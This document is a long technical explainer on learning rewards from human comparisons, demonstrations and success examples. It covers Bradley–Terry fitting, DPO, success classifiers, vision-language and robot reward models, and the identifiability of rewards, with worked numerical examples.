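Much of this method is still in use. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar call Bradley–Terry the predominant approach, and describe the standard procedure as fitting a reward model to comparisons, then using reinforcement learning to train the language model. AI systems now supply some of the comparisons. Some features of the 2017 method did not carry over to language models. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, and neither they nor Ouyang and colleagues included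 an allowance for random answers in their loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which limits the loss from one mistaken click to about 3. Without this allowance, a mistaken click on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, so careless evaluators can have more influence on the scores.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the objective described earlier, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is

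π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this policy into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z(x) − β D(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero by setting π equal to π*.

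In the earlier example, a prompt had two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and the starting model gave each a probability of 50 percent. At β = 0.5, the formula gives the first answer a probability of 88 percent. At β = 2, which penalizes departures from the starting model more heavily, it gives 62 percent.

The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

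Calculating Z(x) is impractical because it sums over every possible answer. However, it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it is exactly the kind of constant that the Bradley–Terry model ignores. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss makes Z(x) cancel:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β ln [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)])

Here w is the answer that the evaluator preferred and l is the one they rejected. A developer can reduce this loss by adjusting the policy directly. The expression β ln(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. For the 88–12 policy at β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72, which differ by 1, as the original rewards did.

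Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore doesn't restrict which preferences a developer can represent. In training, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it adjusts most for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers tried a version without this weighting, the language model's output could degenerate.

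"Direct Preference Optimization" compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, on the Reddit summarization task. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's beat them 57 percent of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. These differences are modest, and the largest models had about 6 billion parameters. DPO's clearer benefit is its simpler procedure, since PPO has to keep generating and scoring new answers during training.

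DPO's simplicity makes failures harder to diagnose. Leike and colleagues wanted a separate reward model so that developers could check the scores and the policy separately. In DPO, the policy is by definition the best one for its implicit reward, so if the policy behaves badly, the implicit reward must be wrong too.

### Scores without a hidden scale

DPO and ordinary reward modelling both assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose. Pukdee and colleagues ask what the fit recovers if no true scores lie behind the choices. They start from the recorded data: a prompt, a winner and a loser for each comparison. For every pair of answers that evaluators compared, these data give the share of comparisons each answer won. Those win rates exist whether or not anyone has a scale of quality in mind. The researchers then ask whether a single score for each answer can reproduce all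 the win rates.

It can if winners and losers are independent of each other, given the prompt. Imagine someone who builds a dataset by drawing each winner from a pool of good answers and each loser from a pool of bad ones, without looking at one when choosing the other. If p₊(y) is the frequency of answer y among the winners and p₋(y) is its frequency among the losers, then the odds that A beats B are

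[p₊(A) × p₋(B)] / [p₊(B) × p₋(A)]

These odds have the Bradley–Terry form, with the score

r(y) = ln [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

Suppose there are three answers. A makes up 4/7 of the winners and 1/7 of the losers, B makes up 2/7 of each, and C makes up 1/7 of the winners and 4/7 of the losers. Their scores are then ln 4, 0 and −ln 4. An answer's score measures how much more common it is among winners than among losers, so it describes the dataset and doesn't require assuming that people rate answers on an internal scale. Pukdee and colleagues note that the score resembles DPO's implicit reward, which is also the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities.

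Conversely, if Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the win rates, some dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same rates, but the winners and losers in the actual dataset may not be independent. Independence fails badly if someone writes each winner by editing the loser, because the two answers are then closely related. Pukdee and colleagues treat such editing as a warning that the model may be misspecified. They also admit that independence may be difficult to test in data as complicated as text.

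### When the win rates do not fit

In the three-answer example, A beats B 80 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time. Each reward gap is ln 4, so the gap between A and C is 2 ln 4. The model therefore predicts that A beats C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 percent of the time.

Real evaluators could easily choose A over C only 60 percent of the time, for example if A corrects an obvious slip in B and B corrects one in C, but A and C differ so much in style that evaluators are divided. No set of scores can produce this 60 percent along with 80 percent for A over B and 80 percent for B over C, because the score gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which are each ln 4.

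Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair, between the observed win rate and the predicted one. The weights are proportional to how often the dataset contains each pair. The fit is therefore a projection, meaning the closest set of win rates that the Bradley–Terry model can produce. If all three pairs are equally common, the best gaps are about 0.58 instead of 1.39. Every prediction is then wrong, as the middle column shows:

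| Comparison | Observed | Fit: all pairs equally common | Fit: A–C a tenth as common | Fit: A–C ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 64% | 77% | 56% |
| B beats C | 80% | 64% | 77% | 56% |
| A beats C | 60% | 76% | 92% | 62% |

At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With one comparison of each pair on average, A wins 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times, and the fit predicts 0.64 + 0.76 = 1.4.

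The last two columns show that the reward also depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect. The evaluators behave identically in all three cases, but the reward gap between A and B is more than four times as large when A–C comparisons are rare as when they are common. With the same KL penalty, the larger gap would move the policy further from its starting model.

Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley–Terry scores, only one of which followed the model exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, both fits came close to those scores, but the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model and 6.6 for those that did not.

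### Preferences that go in a circle

With win rates of 80, 80 and 60 percent, the answers still have a clear order, and all three fits preserve it. Intransitive preferences have no such order. Suppose evaluators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80 percent of the time. If all pairs are equally common, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, losing the strong preferences in the data. A weaker cycle can arise even when every evaluator is consistent. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then each of those three choices wins 67 percent of the time. Consistent evaluators can't exceed that rate for all three choices at once, so at 80 percent some evaluators must have circular preferences themselves.

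If comparisons between A and C are only a tenth as common as the others, the fit instead ranks A first and C last. It predicts that A beats C 88 percent of the time, although evaluators chose C in 80 percent of those comparisons.

One way to handle such preferences is to drop scores and look for a policy that does well in direct contests. Rafailov and colleagues describe one such policy from earlier research, the von Neumann winner, which wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. In the circular example, choosing A, B and C with equal probability is a von Neumann winner.

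The way developers collect data can hide intransitivity. If a contractor ranks nine answers from best to worst, as InstructGPT's contractors might, all 36 resulting pairs agree with the ranking, so they cannot contain a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). The same contractor might have produced a cycle if shown the pairs separately. Pukdee and colleagues call transitivity a well-known limitation of the Bradley–Terry model and cite several methods that try to overcome it.

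### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is right, the scores can be learned faster from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues trace the difference to two quantities, one of which is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two answers. If the learned gap is off by less than the margin, the answers stay in the right order, so a reward model with rough scores can still correctly rank answers separated by a large margin.

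Connectivity measures how well the recorded comparisons constrain the scores that matter in use. If evaluators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, the dataset doesn't determine whether A is better than C. Formally, connectivity is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their disagreement about the gaps in the recorded comparisons to their disagreement on the test cases. A value near zero means that two reward functions could nearly agree on the recorded comparisons and still disagree on the test cases. The guaranteed accuracy improves with both quantities, but a dataset with tiny margins can remain hard to learn from however well connected it is.

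To try this on real data, the researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested them all on prompts and answers from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

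SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback gives the best accuracy, with a larger margin than SHP but less connectivity.

Four datasets are too few to establish the explanation, and they differ in many other ways. UltraFeedback would probably have come first anyway, since its training and test comparisons have the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin than HH-RLHF and about a quarter of the connectivity, yet its accuracy is no worse. The test used another reward model to label the correct answers, so accuracy measures agreement with that model, not directly with people.

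## Scoring behaviour by its resemblance to successful examples

A comparison shows which of two attempts is better, but both may be failures. An example of success, such as a photograph of a clean table, shows what the finished task looks like. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, point out that the person only has to show the outcome and need not know how to reach it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, add that a person could set up the result with two arms even if the robot has only one, or find pictures of the result on the internet.

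To turn such examples into a reward, a developer trains a success classifier, labelling the examples 1 and a set of other states 0. With equal numbers of each label, the best possible classifier gives a state s the score

D(s) = p(s) / [p(s) + q(s)]

where p(s) is how common the state is among the successes and q(s) is how common it is among the other states, called negatives. If bare tables make up 20 percent of the successes and 1 percent of the negatives, a bare table scores 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95.

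The score therefore depends on the negatives as much as on the successes. It is also undefined for a state in neither set. If no photograph shows a table with the dirty plates hidden under a cloth, the network's inductive bias determines the score for that table.

### Ten failures for every success

Even a very accurate classifier can fail when a robot searches widely for behaviour that passes. Suppose a robot tries 10,000 behaviours and only one cleans the table. The classifier passes every success and 0.1 percent of failures, so it would make about one mistake on a test set of 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures. But in the search, it passes the one success and about ten failures (9,999 × 0.001), so only about 1 in 11 of the behaviours that pass is a success.

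Because successes are rare, a classifier can pass many failures for each success. If it passes ten, cutting its error rate to a tenth would reduce that to about one, but a search ten times as large that still contained only one success would raise it back to about ten.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the robot's behaviours as random draws. In reinforcement learning, a robot that finds one failure that passes as a success will produce more like it. The failure may also be easier to find than a real success, as hovering in front of the camera was for the simulated hand. Choosing the highest-scoring behaviour, instead of accepting any that passes, helps only if the real success scores higher than every failure.

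Fu and colleagues tested a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks, using states from a randomly acting robot as the negatives. They compared it with their own method, VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier and adds the states that the policy has just visited to the negatives. A third agent received the true signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs:

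| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" crawling to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant made almost no progress. It started 3 metres from its goal, so random movement produced no near misses, and the classifier was never trained to distinguish them from successes. In VICE, a pose that wrongly earns a high score soon becomes common among the negative examples, which raises q(s) and lowers the score.

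VICE also beat the true signal on two of the tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping, meaning that the learned score can rise as the agent approaches the goal region, whereas the true signal is 0 everywhere outside it. The comparison for the ant is less certain than the one for the arm because the ant's results with the true signal varied widely between runs.

A classifier's score does not specify when, or how often, the agent should succeed. Suppose one plan has a 50 percent chance of success at each of two moments, and another has a 90 percent chance at the first and 10 percent at the second. The first plan is better if the agent should succeed both times, as in balancing a pole (25 percent against 9), but the second is better if once is enough (91 percent against 75). Fu and colleagues let the designer choose between these aims. When a simulated arm had to throw a block at a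 target, the two versions kept the block about equally far from the target on average, but the block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 with the "once is enough" version and 0.36 with the other.

### When the learner's successes count as failures

Using the learner's own attempts as negatives creates a new problem. As the policy improves, more of its attempts are real successes, and the training procedure labels them as failures. VICE rewards the policy with ln D − ln(1 − D), which for the best possible classifier equals ln(p/q). Bare tables still make up 20 percent of the examples:

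| Bare tables among the learner's attempts | Score D | Reward ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.33 | −0.7 |

The table is equally clean in every row, but the score falls because it now measures whether a bare table is less common in the learner's behaviour than in the examples.

Ho and Ermon used the same kind of contest to imitate experts in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Their method, GAIL, learns from recordings of an expert's states and actions instead of examples of final outcomes. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues describe such methods as repeatedly learning a success classifier.

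If the imitation becomes perfect, the discriminator can do no better than chance and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, must output 0.5 in all cases. Every behaviour then earns the same reward, so a developer cannot reuse the discriminator to train another robot. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not class GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL does not recover a reward function.

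Ho and Ermon wanted a policy that acts like the expert, and they questioned why a learner with that aim should first do the extra work of inferring a reward. They also proved that if inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can choose any reward, with no preference among them, then a policy trained on the result visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. This is like Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature counts with a separate feature for every combination, so a designer doesn't have to remember to list features such as potholes.

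Exact matching works badly with limited recordings. If a recorded driver happened never to steer at exactly 3.2 degrees on some stretch of road, an exact match would forbid that angle there. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise differences smoothly. They report that GAIL imitated experts far better than competing methods on simulated physical tasks.

VICE avoids a completely flat reward by building the policy's action probabilities π into the classifier, D = p/(p + π), where the network learns p. The reward ln D − ln(1 − D) then equals ln p − ln π, where ln p is the learned reward and −ln π is a bonus for varied behaviour. When D = 0.5, p can still differ from one action to another, but it equals π and so contains no information that isn't already in the policy.

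### How often the person tried

Examples of success leave out the attempts that failed, and without those, no method can work out how likely a state is to count as a success. Eysenbach and colleagues write the missing information as

P(success | s) = P(s | success) × P(success) / P(s)

where P(s) is how often the person visited state s, whether or not the task was solved there. The examples show P(s | success) but not P(s).

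Their illustration is a person who puts things away, usually on a shelf at eye level, and a robot that mostly moves near the floor. Suppose 80 percent of the success examples show the high shelf and 20 percent the low one, while the robot visits the high shelf 20 percent of the time and the low one 80 percent. If the method uses the robot's visits in place of the person's, the ratio is 80/20 = 4 for the high shelf and 20/80 = 0.25 for the low one, so the high shelf seems 16 times as likely to count as a success. But if the person also visited the shelves 80–20, the two are equally good, and the robot would be reaching for the high shelf unnecessarily.

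Eysenbach and colleagues say that earlier methods made this substitution without stating it. They also offer a cautious alternative, which assumes the least favourable P(s) for each policy. The best policy under that assumption tries to reach many of the success examples, including the difficult ones, so it still works if some of them turn out to be mislabelled.

Their main method, recursive classification of examples, skips the separate reward. It trains one classifier C to predict whether the agent will succeed in the future. The success examples have a target of 1. Every other recorded step has the target

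γw / (1 + γw), where w = C/(1 − C) at the next step

If γ = 0.9 and the classifier outputs 1/3 for the next step, then w = 0.5 and the target for the current step is 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31. Repeating this spreads high predictions backwards from the examples to the steps that lead to them. The ratio C/(1 − C) is a value function in the reinforcement learning sense.

The method was given 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks and outperformed all the competing methods, most of which learned a reward first. It was the only one to make any progress at picking objects from a bin or hammering a nail. In a simpler task, it learned to reach for objects whose sizes differed from those in the examples. However, the classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, so a developer could not treat them as true probabilities of success. Neither this method nor the competing ones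 performed well on the harder tasks when working from images.

### A picture and a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the success examples with a written goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, an existing model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and its training makes the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine similarity between the list g for the goal and the list s for a picture of the robot:

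R = (g · s) / (‖g‖ × ‖s‖)

The cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This method still depends on examples, but the examples are the captioned pictures in CLIP's training data, which nobody selected with this robot in mind.

Much of a picture's list describes things unrelated to the goal, such as the background. The researchers therefore added a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line between its list and the goal sentence's list. Before scoring a picture, they could shift its list part or all of the way to the nearest point on that line, which removes differences unrelated to kneeling. A partial shift usually worked better than a full shift or none, perhaps because the line doesn't capture everything that matters.

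A simulated humanoid learned five of the eight tasks the researchers tried, succeeding in every trial at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64 percent of trials at putting its hands on its hips, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. A trial counted as a success if a human judged that the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The researchers warn that this evaluation was very basic and might be biased.

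The images also had to resemble CLIP's training images. In a standard test where a car must climb a hill, training failed with the original plain graphics and succeeded once the researchers added realistic textures. They attribute their failures to unrealistic images and CLIP's weak spatial reasoning. Of the CLIP models they tried, only the largest worked for teaching kneeling, the lotus position, raised arms and the splits, so they expected bigger models to overcome many of these limits.

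### Robot reward models that have seen few failures

Newer reward models watch a video of a robot, read the instruction, and score each frame. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that these models reward bad behaviour too highly because their training data contain too little of it. Robot failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers often discard those that do occur because imitation learning needs good demonstrations.

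They tested three models that make up for missing failures in different ways:

- ReWiND learns from expert recordings, with a target score that rises steadily from the first frame to the last. Its failures are artificial, made by altering successful recordings.
- GVL needs no robot training. It gives a general vision-language model, in this test GPT-5, the frames in random order and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each.
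- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on automatically generated progress labels. It also takes in a picture of the goal.

The test used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites run robot policies on real hardware and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Each task had two to six attempts. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, the researchers checked whether the reward model's total over all frames put the two in the same order, which random guessing would do half the time.

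On pick-and-place tasks, the three models ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring, and to between 52 and 62 percent on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The tool-use figures are less precise because there were only 47 of those tasks, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks. Adding up frame scores could also rank a longer recording above a better one, if their lengths differed.

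In a separate example, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifted the lid and moved it towards the table, but knocked the bowl. All three models still gave high rewards, because the video showed steady progress towards the visible goal.

Tian and colleagues added real failures to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining, to see whether they would help. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as pick-and-place and pushing, where a failure is usually obvious, but not on tool use. Adding a score for each frame of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10 percent on tool use and pouring.

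GVL generated those frame-by-frame scores; no human wrote them. The researchers ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The failure descriptions and the preferences both came from the test tasks, so the gains show that a model can use information about the task at hand. They are weaker evidence that a general collection of failures would improve its judgement on new tasks. The experiment also covered only one of the three models.

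Tian and colleagues answer several objections. One is that vision-language models have already seen many accidents and failures online. They reply that this material rarely shows a robot's mistakes together with a person's judgement of how bad they are. They accept that cameras miss forces, touch and sound, but say this cannot explain the whole problem, since people judged the same behaviour accurately without those signals. They argue that having reward models report their uncertainty would not replace collecting failures because, as the earlier calculation showed, a developer who has only successes cannot measure how often a model gives failures a passing score. Hand-written formal rules have been hard to extend to open-ended tasks, though they might work alongside learned rewards.

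They mainly want laboratories and companies to stop throwing away failures that already happen in testing and everyday use, and to publish them with consistent labels. They also call for simulated failures, more shared testing on real robots, and benchmarks with detailed human scores.

### Training on failures and comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Failures are hard to score for progress, because a failed attempt may advance, slip back and advance again, and labelling each frame is expensive. Robometer therefore learns frame-by-frame progress only from successful recordings, and also learns to predict which of two recordings better fits the instruction. Failed recordings can then be used in training without progress scores, by comparing them with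 successful ones.

The training procedure creates these comparisons without new human judgements. It pairs a success with a failure, a recording of the right task with one of the wrong task, or a normal recording with one that runs partly backwards. Both recordings in a pair have eight frames, so the model cannot infer quality from length.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, about 0 if the order is random, and −1 if it is reversed. One test used real scenes absent from the training data, and the other used LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks. The middle column gives the correlation between reward and time in successful videos, a common test of whether a model can track progress.

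| Training | τ, unseen real scenes | Progress in successes, same scenes | τ, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Progress and comparisons, no real failures | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82 percent. The middle column barely changes across the three models, so they would have scored almost the same in a test on successes alone.

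These results partly support Tian and colleagues' diagnosis. Real failures improved the ranking in both tests, and on LIBERO-90 they had a larger effect than anything else in the table. On the unseen real scenes, however, comparisons raised τ by 0.23 without any real failures, and adding the failures raised it by another 0.10, so much of the problem there was how the model learned from its data. The failures also made the training set larger (on LIBERO, 1,929 failures were added to 1,709 successes), and the table includes no version with the same number of extra successes instead.

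The underlying model also mattered. The researchers trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, which has no pre-trained vision-language model, in the same way, with failures included. Its τ was 0.01 on the real scenes and −0.14 on LIBERO-90.

Better ranking also led to better robot learning. Liang and colleagues started with a robot policy that succeeded in 20 percent of trials at a simple task. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward, a rival reward model. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, a false positive that ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

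Robometer still misses some failures. In a failure-detection test, its F1 score averaged 0.81 but was only 0.58 for folding a towel. F1 accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Liang and colleagues expect errors on rare or subtle failures that differ from the common patterns in the training data. They also note that the model cannot detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effects are visible, which partly supports the objection about missing signals.

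## What demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

Better data, such as Robometer's recorded failures, can correct some errors in a learned reward. Other errors would remain with any amount of data, because two different rewards can lead a person to give exactly the same demonstrations or choices. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out all others, and only partially identifiable if several rewards would still fit.

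In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined by listing the changes to a reward that would not alter the data.

One such change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A perfectly rational person would behave as before. As in the park example, a learner can detect the scaling from a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour only if it knows the rationality coefficient b.

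Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the reward may also depend on the next state s′. The potential is 0 once the episode has ended. Entering a state with a high potential adds a bonus to the reward, and leaving it subtracts that bonus. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. The total reward therefore changes by the same amount for every route from the same start, so the best route does not change.

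### A junction with two rewards

Suppose a person at A has two options. Action a earns nothing and leads to B, where the only available action earns 1 and ends the episode. Action d earns 0.5 and ends the episode immediately. The discount factor is 0.9. Shaping with a potential of 2 at B and 0 elsewhere gives these rewards:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a, from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
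| The action at B | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Action d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Return from the route through B | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Return from d | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The routes have values of 0.9 and 0.5 under both reward functions, so both predict the same behaviour at A, even from a Boltzmann-rational person. But the true function rewards what happens at B, while the shaped one rewards setting out and penalises what happens at B.

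The difference matters if the environment later changes so that action a leads to a dead end worth 0. The best choice under the true reward would then be d, but a system that had learned "1.8 for taking a at A" would still take a.

The shaping formula itself would avoid this mistake, because it gives the bonus for arriving at B, not for taking action a. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping of this form preserves the best policies in every environment. But nobody has demonstrated a trip from A to the dead end, so the reward for that trip is determined by the method's inductive bias rather than by the demonstrations.

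### Demonstrations and comparisons side by side

Skalse and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of data. The table assumes that the learner has unlimited data, a correct behavioural model and, where choices are noisy, the right value of b.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |
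| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping; redistribution between the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | None, for steps that can occur |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Positive scaling, and in some environments other changes that preserve the order |

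An optimal person at the junction always takes a. This shows only that the route through B is worth more than d, so a reward of −1,000 for d would fit as well as 0.5. To construct other rewards that fit, one can invent any value Ψ(s) for each state and then choose rewards that satisfy

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and only for them. Here E is the average over the possible next states. In words, each optimal action gets exactly the reward needed to reach the invented value, and every other action gets anything smaller.

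A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes d, and we can infer the gap of 0.4 between the routes from how often they do. Their demonstrations still don't determine the potential shaping or how an action's reward depends on its result. Suppose a bus goes to the beach or the town with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for the beach and 0 for the town average 0.5, as do rewards of −10 for the beach and 11 for the town. The decision to board depends only on the average, so we can't use it to tell which rewards the person has.

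Comparisons of whole episodes from A do not reveal the shaping either, since the gap is 0.4 under both rewards, but comparisons of short clips do. With b = 1, an evaluator using the true reward would prefer a clip of action a to a clip of action d 38 percent of the time (0 against 0.5), compared with 79 percent under the shaped reward (1.8 against 0.5). This assumes that evaluators count only what happens within a clip. Someone who liked the first clip because B is a promising place to be would give answers closer to those expected under the shaped reward.

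The result for clips also requires clips of different lengths, including, in principle, an empty one, which sets the zero point. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison but can change the best policy. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward at the junction makes the route through B worth −1 and d worth −0.5, so the best choice switches to d.

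Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward function than noiseless ones. An evaluator who never errs always prefers the better clip, however small the gap in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators err more often when the gap is smaller, so the error rate reveals its size. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not reveal the size of the gap.

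### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data would give the same result. By that standard, much of the ambiguity is harmless for training a policy in the environment where people supplied the data. A robot trained on the shaped reward at the original junction would correctly take a.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. If the demonstrator is optimal, a reward that fits is guaranteed only to have the same best policy as the true one, except in trivial environments. This guarantee is limited because reinforcement learning often fails to find the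 best policy. For example, a robot that cannot manage the best route needs a reward that correctly identifies the second best.

Even noiseless comparisons in an unchanged environment can fail to determine the best action if actions have random results. Suppose an evaluator always prefers a good outcome to a middling one and a middling one to a bad one. Values of 1, 0.6 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do values of 1, 0.4 and 0. A robot choosing between a certain middling outcome and an even chance of the good or bad one should take the certain outcome under the first set of values and the gamble under the second.

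Ambiguity is most dangerous when the environment changes. If the bus starts going to the beach 90 percent of the time, boarding is worth 0.9 with the first pair of rewards and −7.9 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of an action's possible results change, then for any number, some reward fits the old demonstrations and gives the action that average value.

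That result weakens the main argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a learned reward would still apply in a new environment. The proof lets rewards depend on the next state and does not hold for simpler rewards that depend only on the state and action. But simpler rewards can also fail to transfer, as the dead end shows. A learned reward may still transfer well if the method's inductive bias favours the right one, but the data do not guarantee this.

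### Watching the same person in a second setting

Cao and colleagues describe exactly how much freedom remains when the reward depends only on the state and action. They assume a person who maximises return plus an entropy bonus of known size λ. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward fits the observed policy π and makes v the person's value function, in the reinforcement learning sense:

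R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. The missing 100 are the values v(s), one for each state. A person's choices depend on both an action's immediate reward and what it leads to, and one policy is not enough to separate the two.

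Changing the person's circumstances can separate them. At the junction, with λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds of taking a instead of d is

R(a) − R(d) + γR(B)

where R(B) is the reward for the action at B. The table gives the resulting rates:

| Setting | Takes a, true reward | Takes a, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 60% | 60% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| Discount factor 0.9, a leads to the dead end | 38% | 79% |

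If the person behaves as in the first column, the logarithm of the odds falls from 0.4 to 0 when the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The drop must equal 0.4 × R(B), so R(B) is 1. R(a) − R(d) is then −0.5, which rules out the shaped reward.

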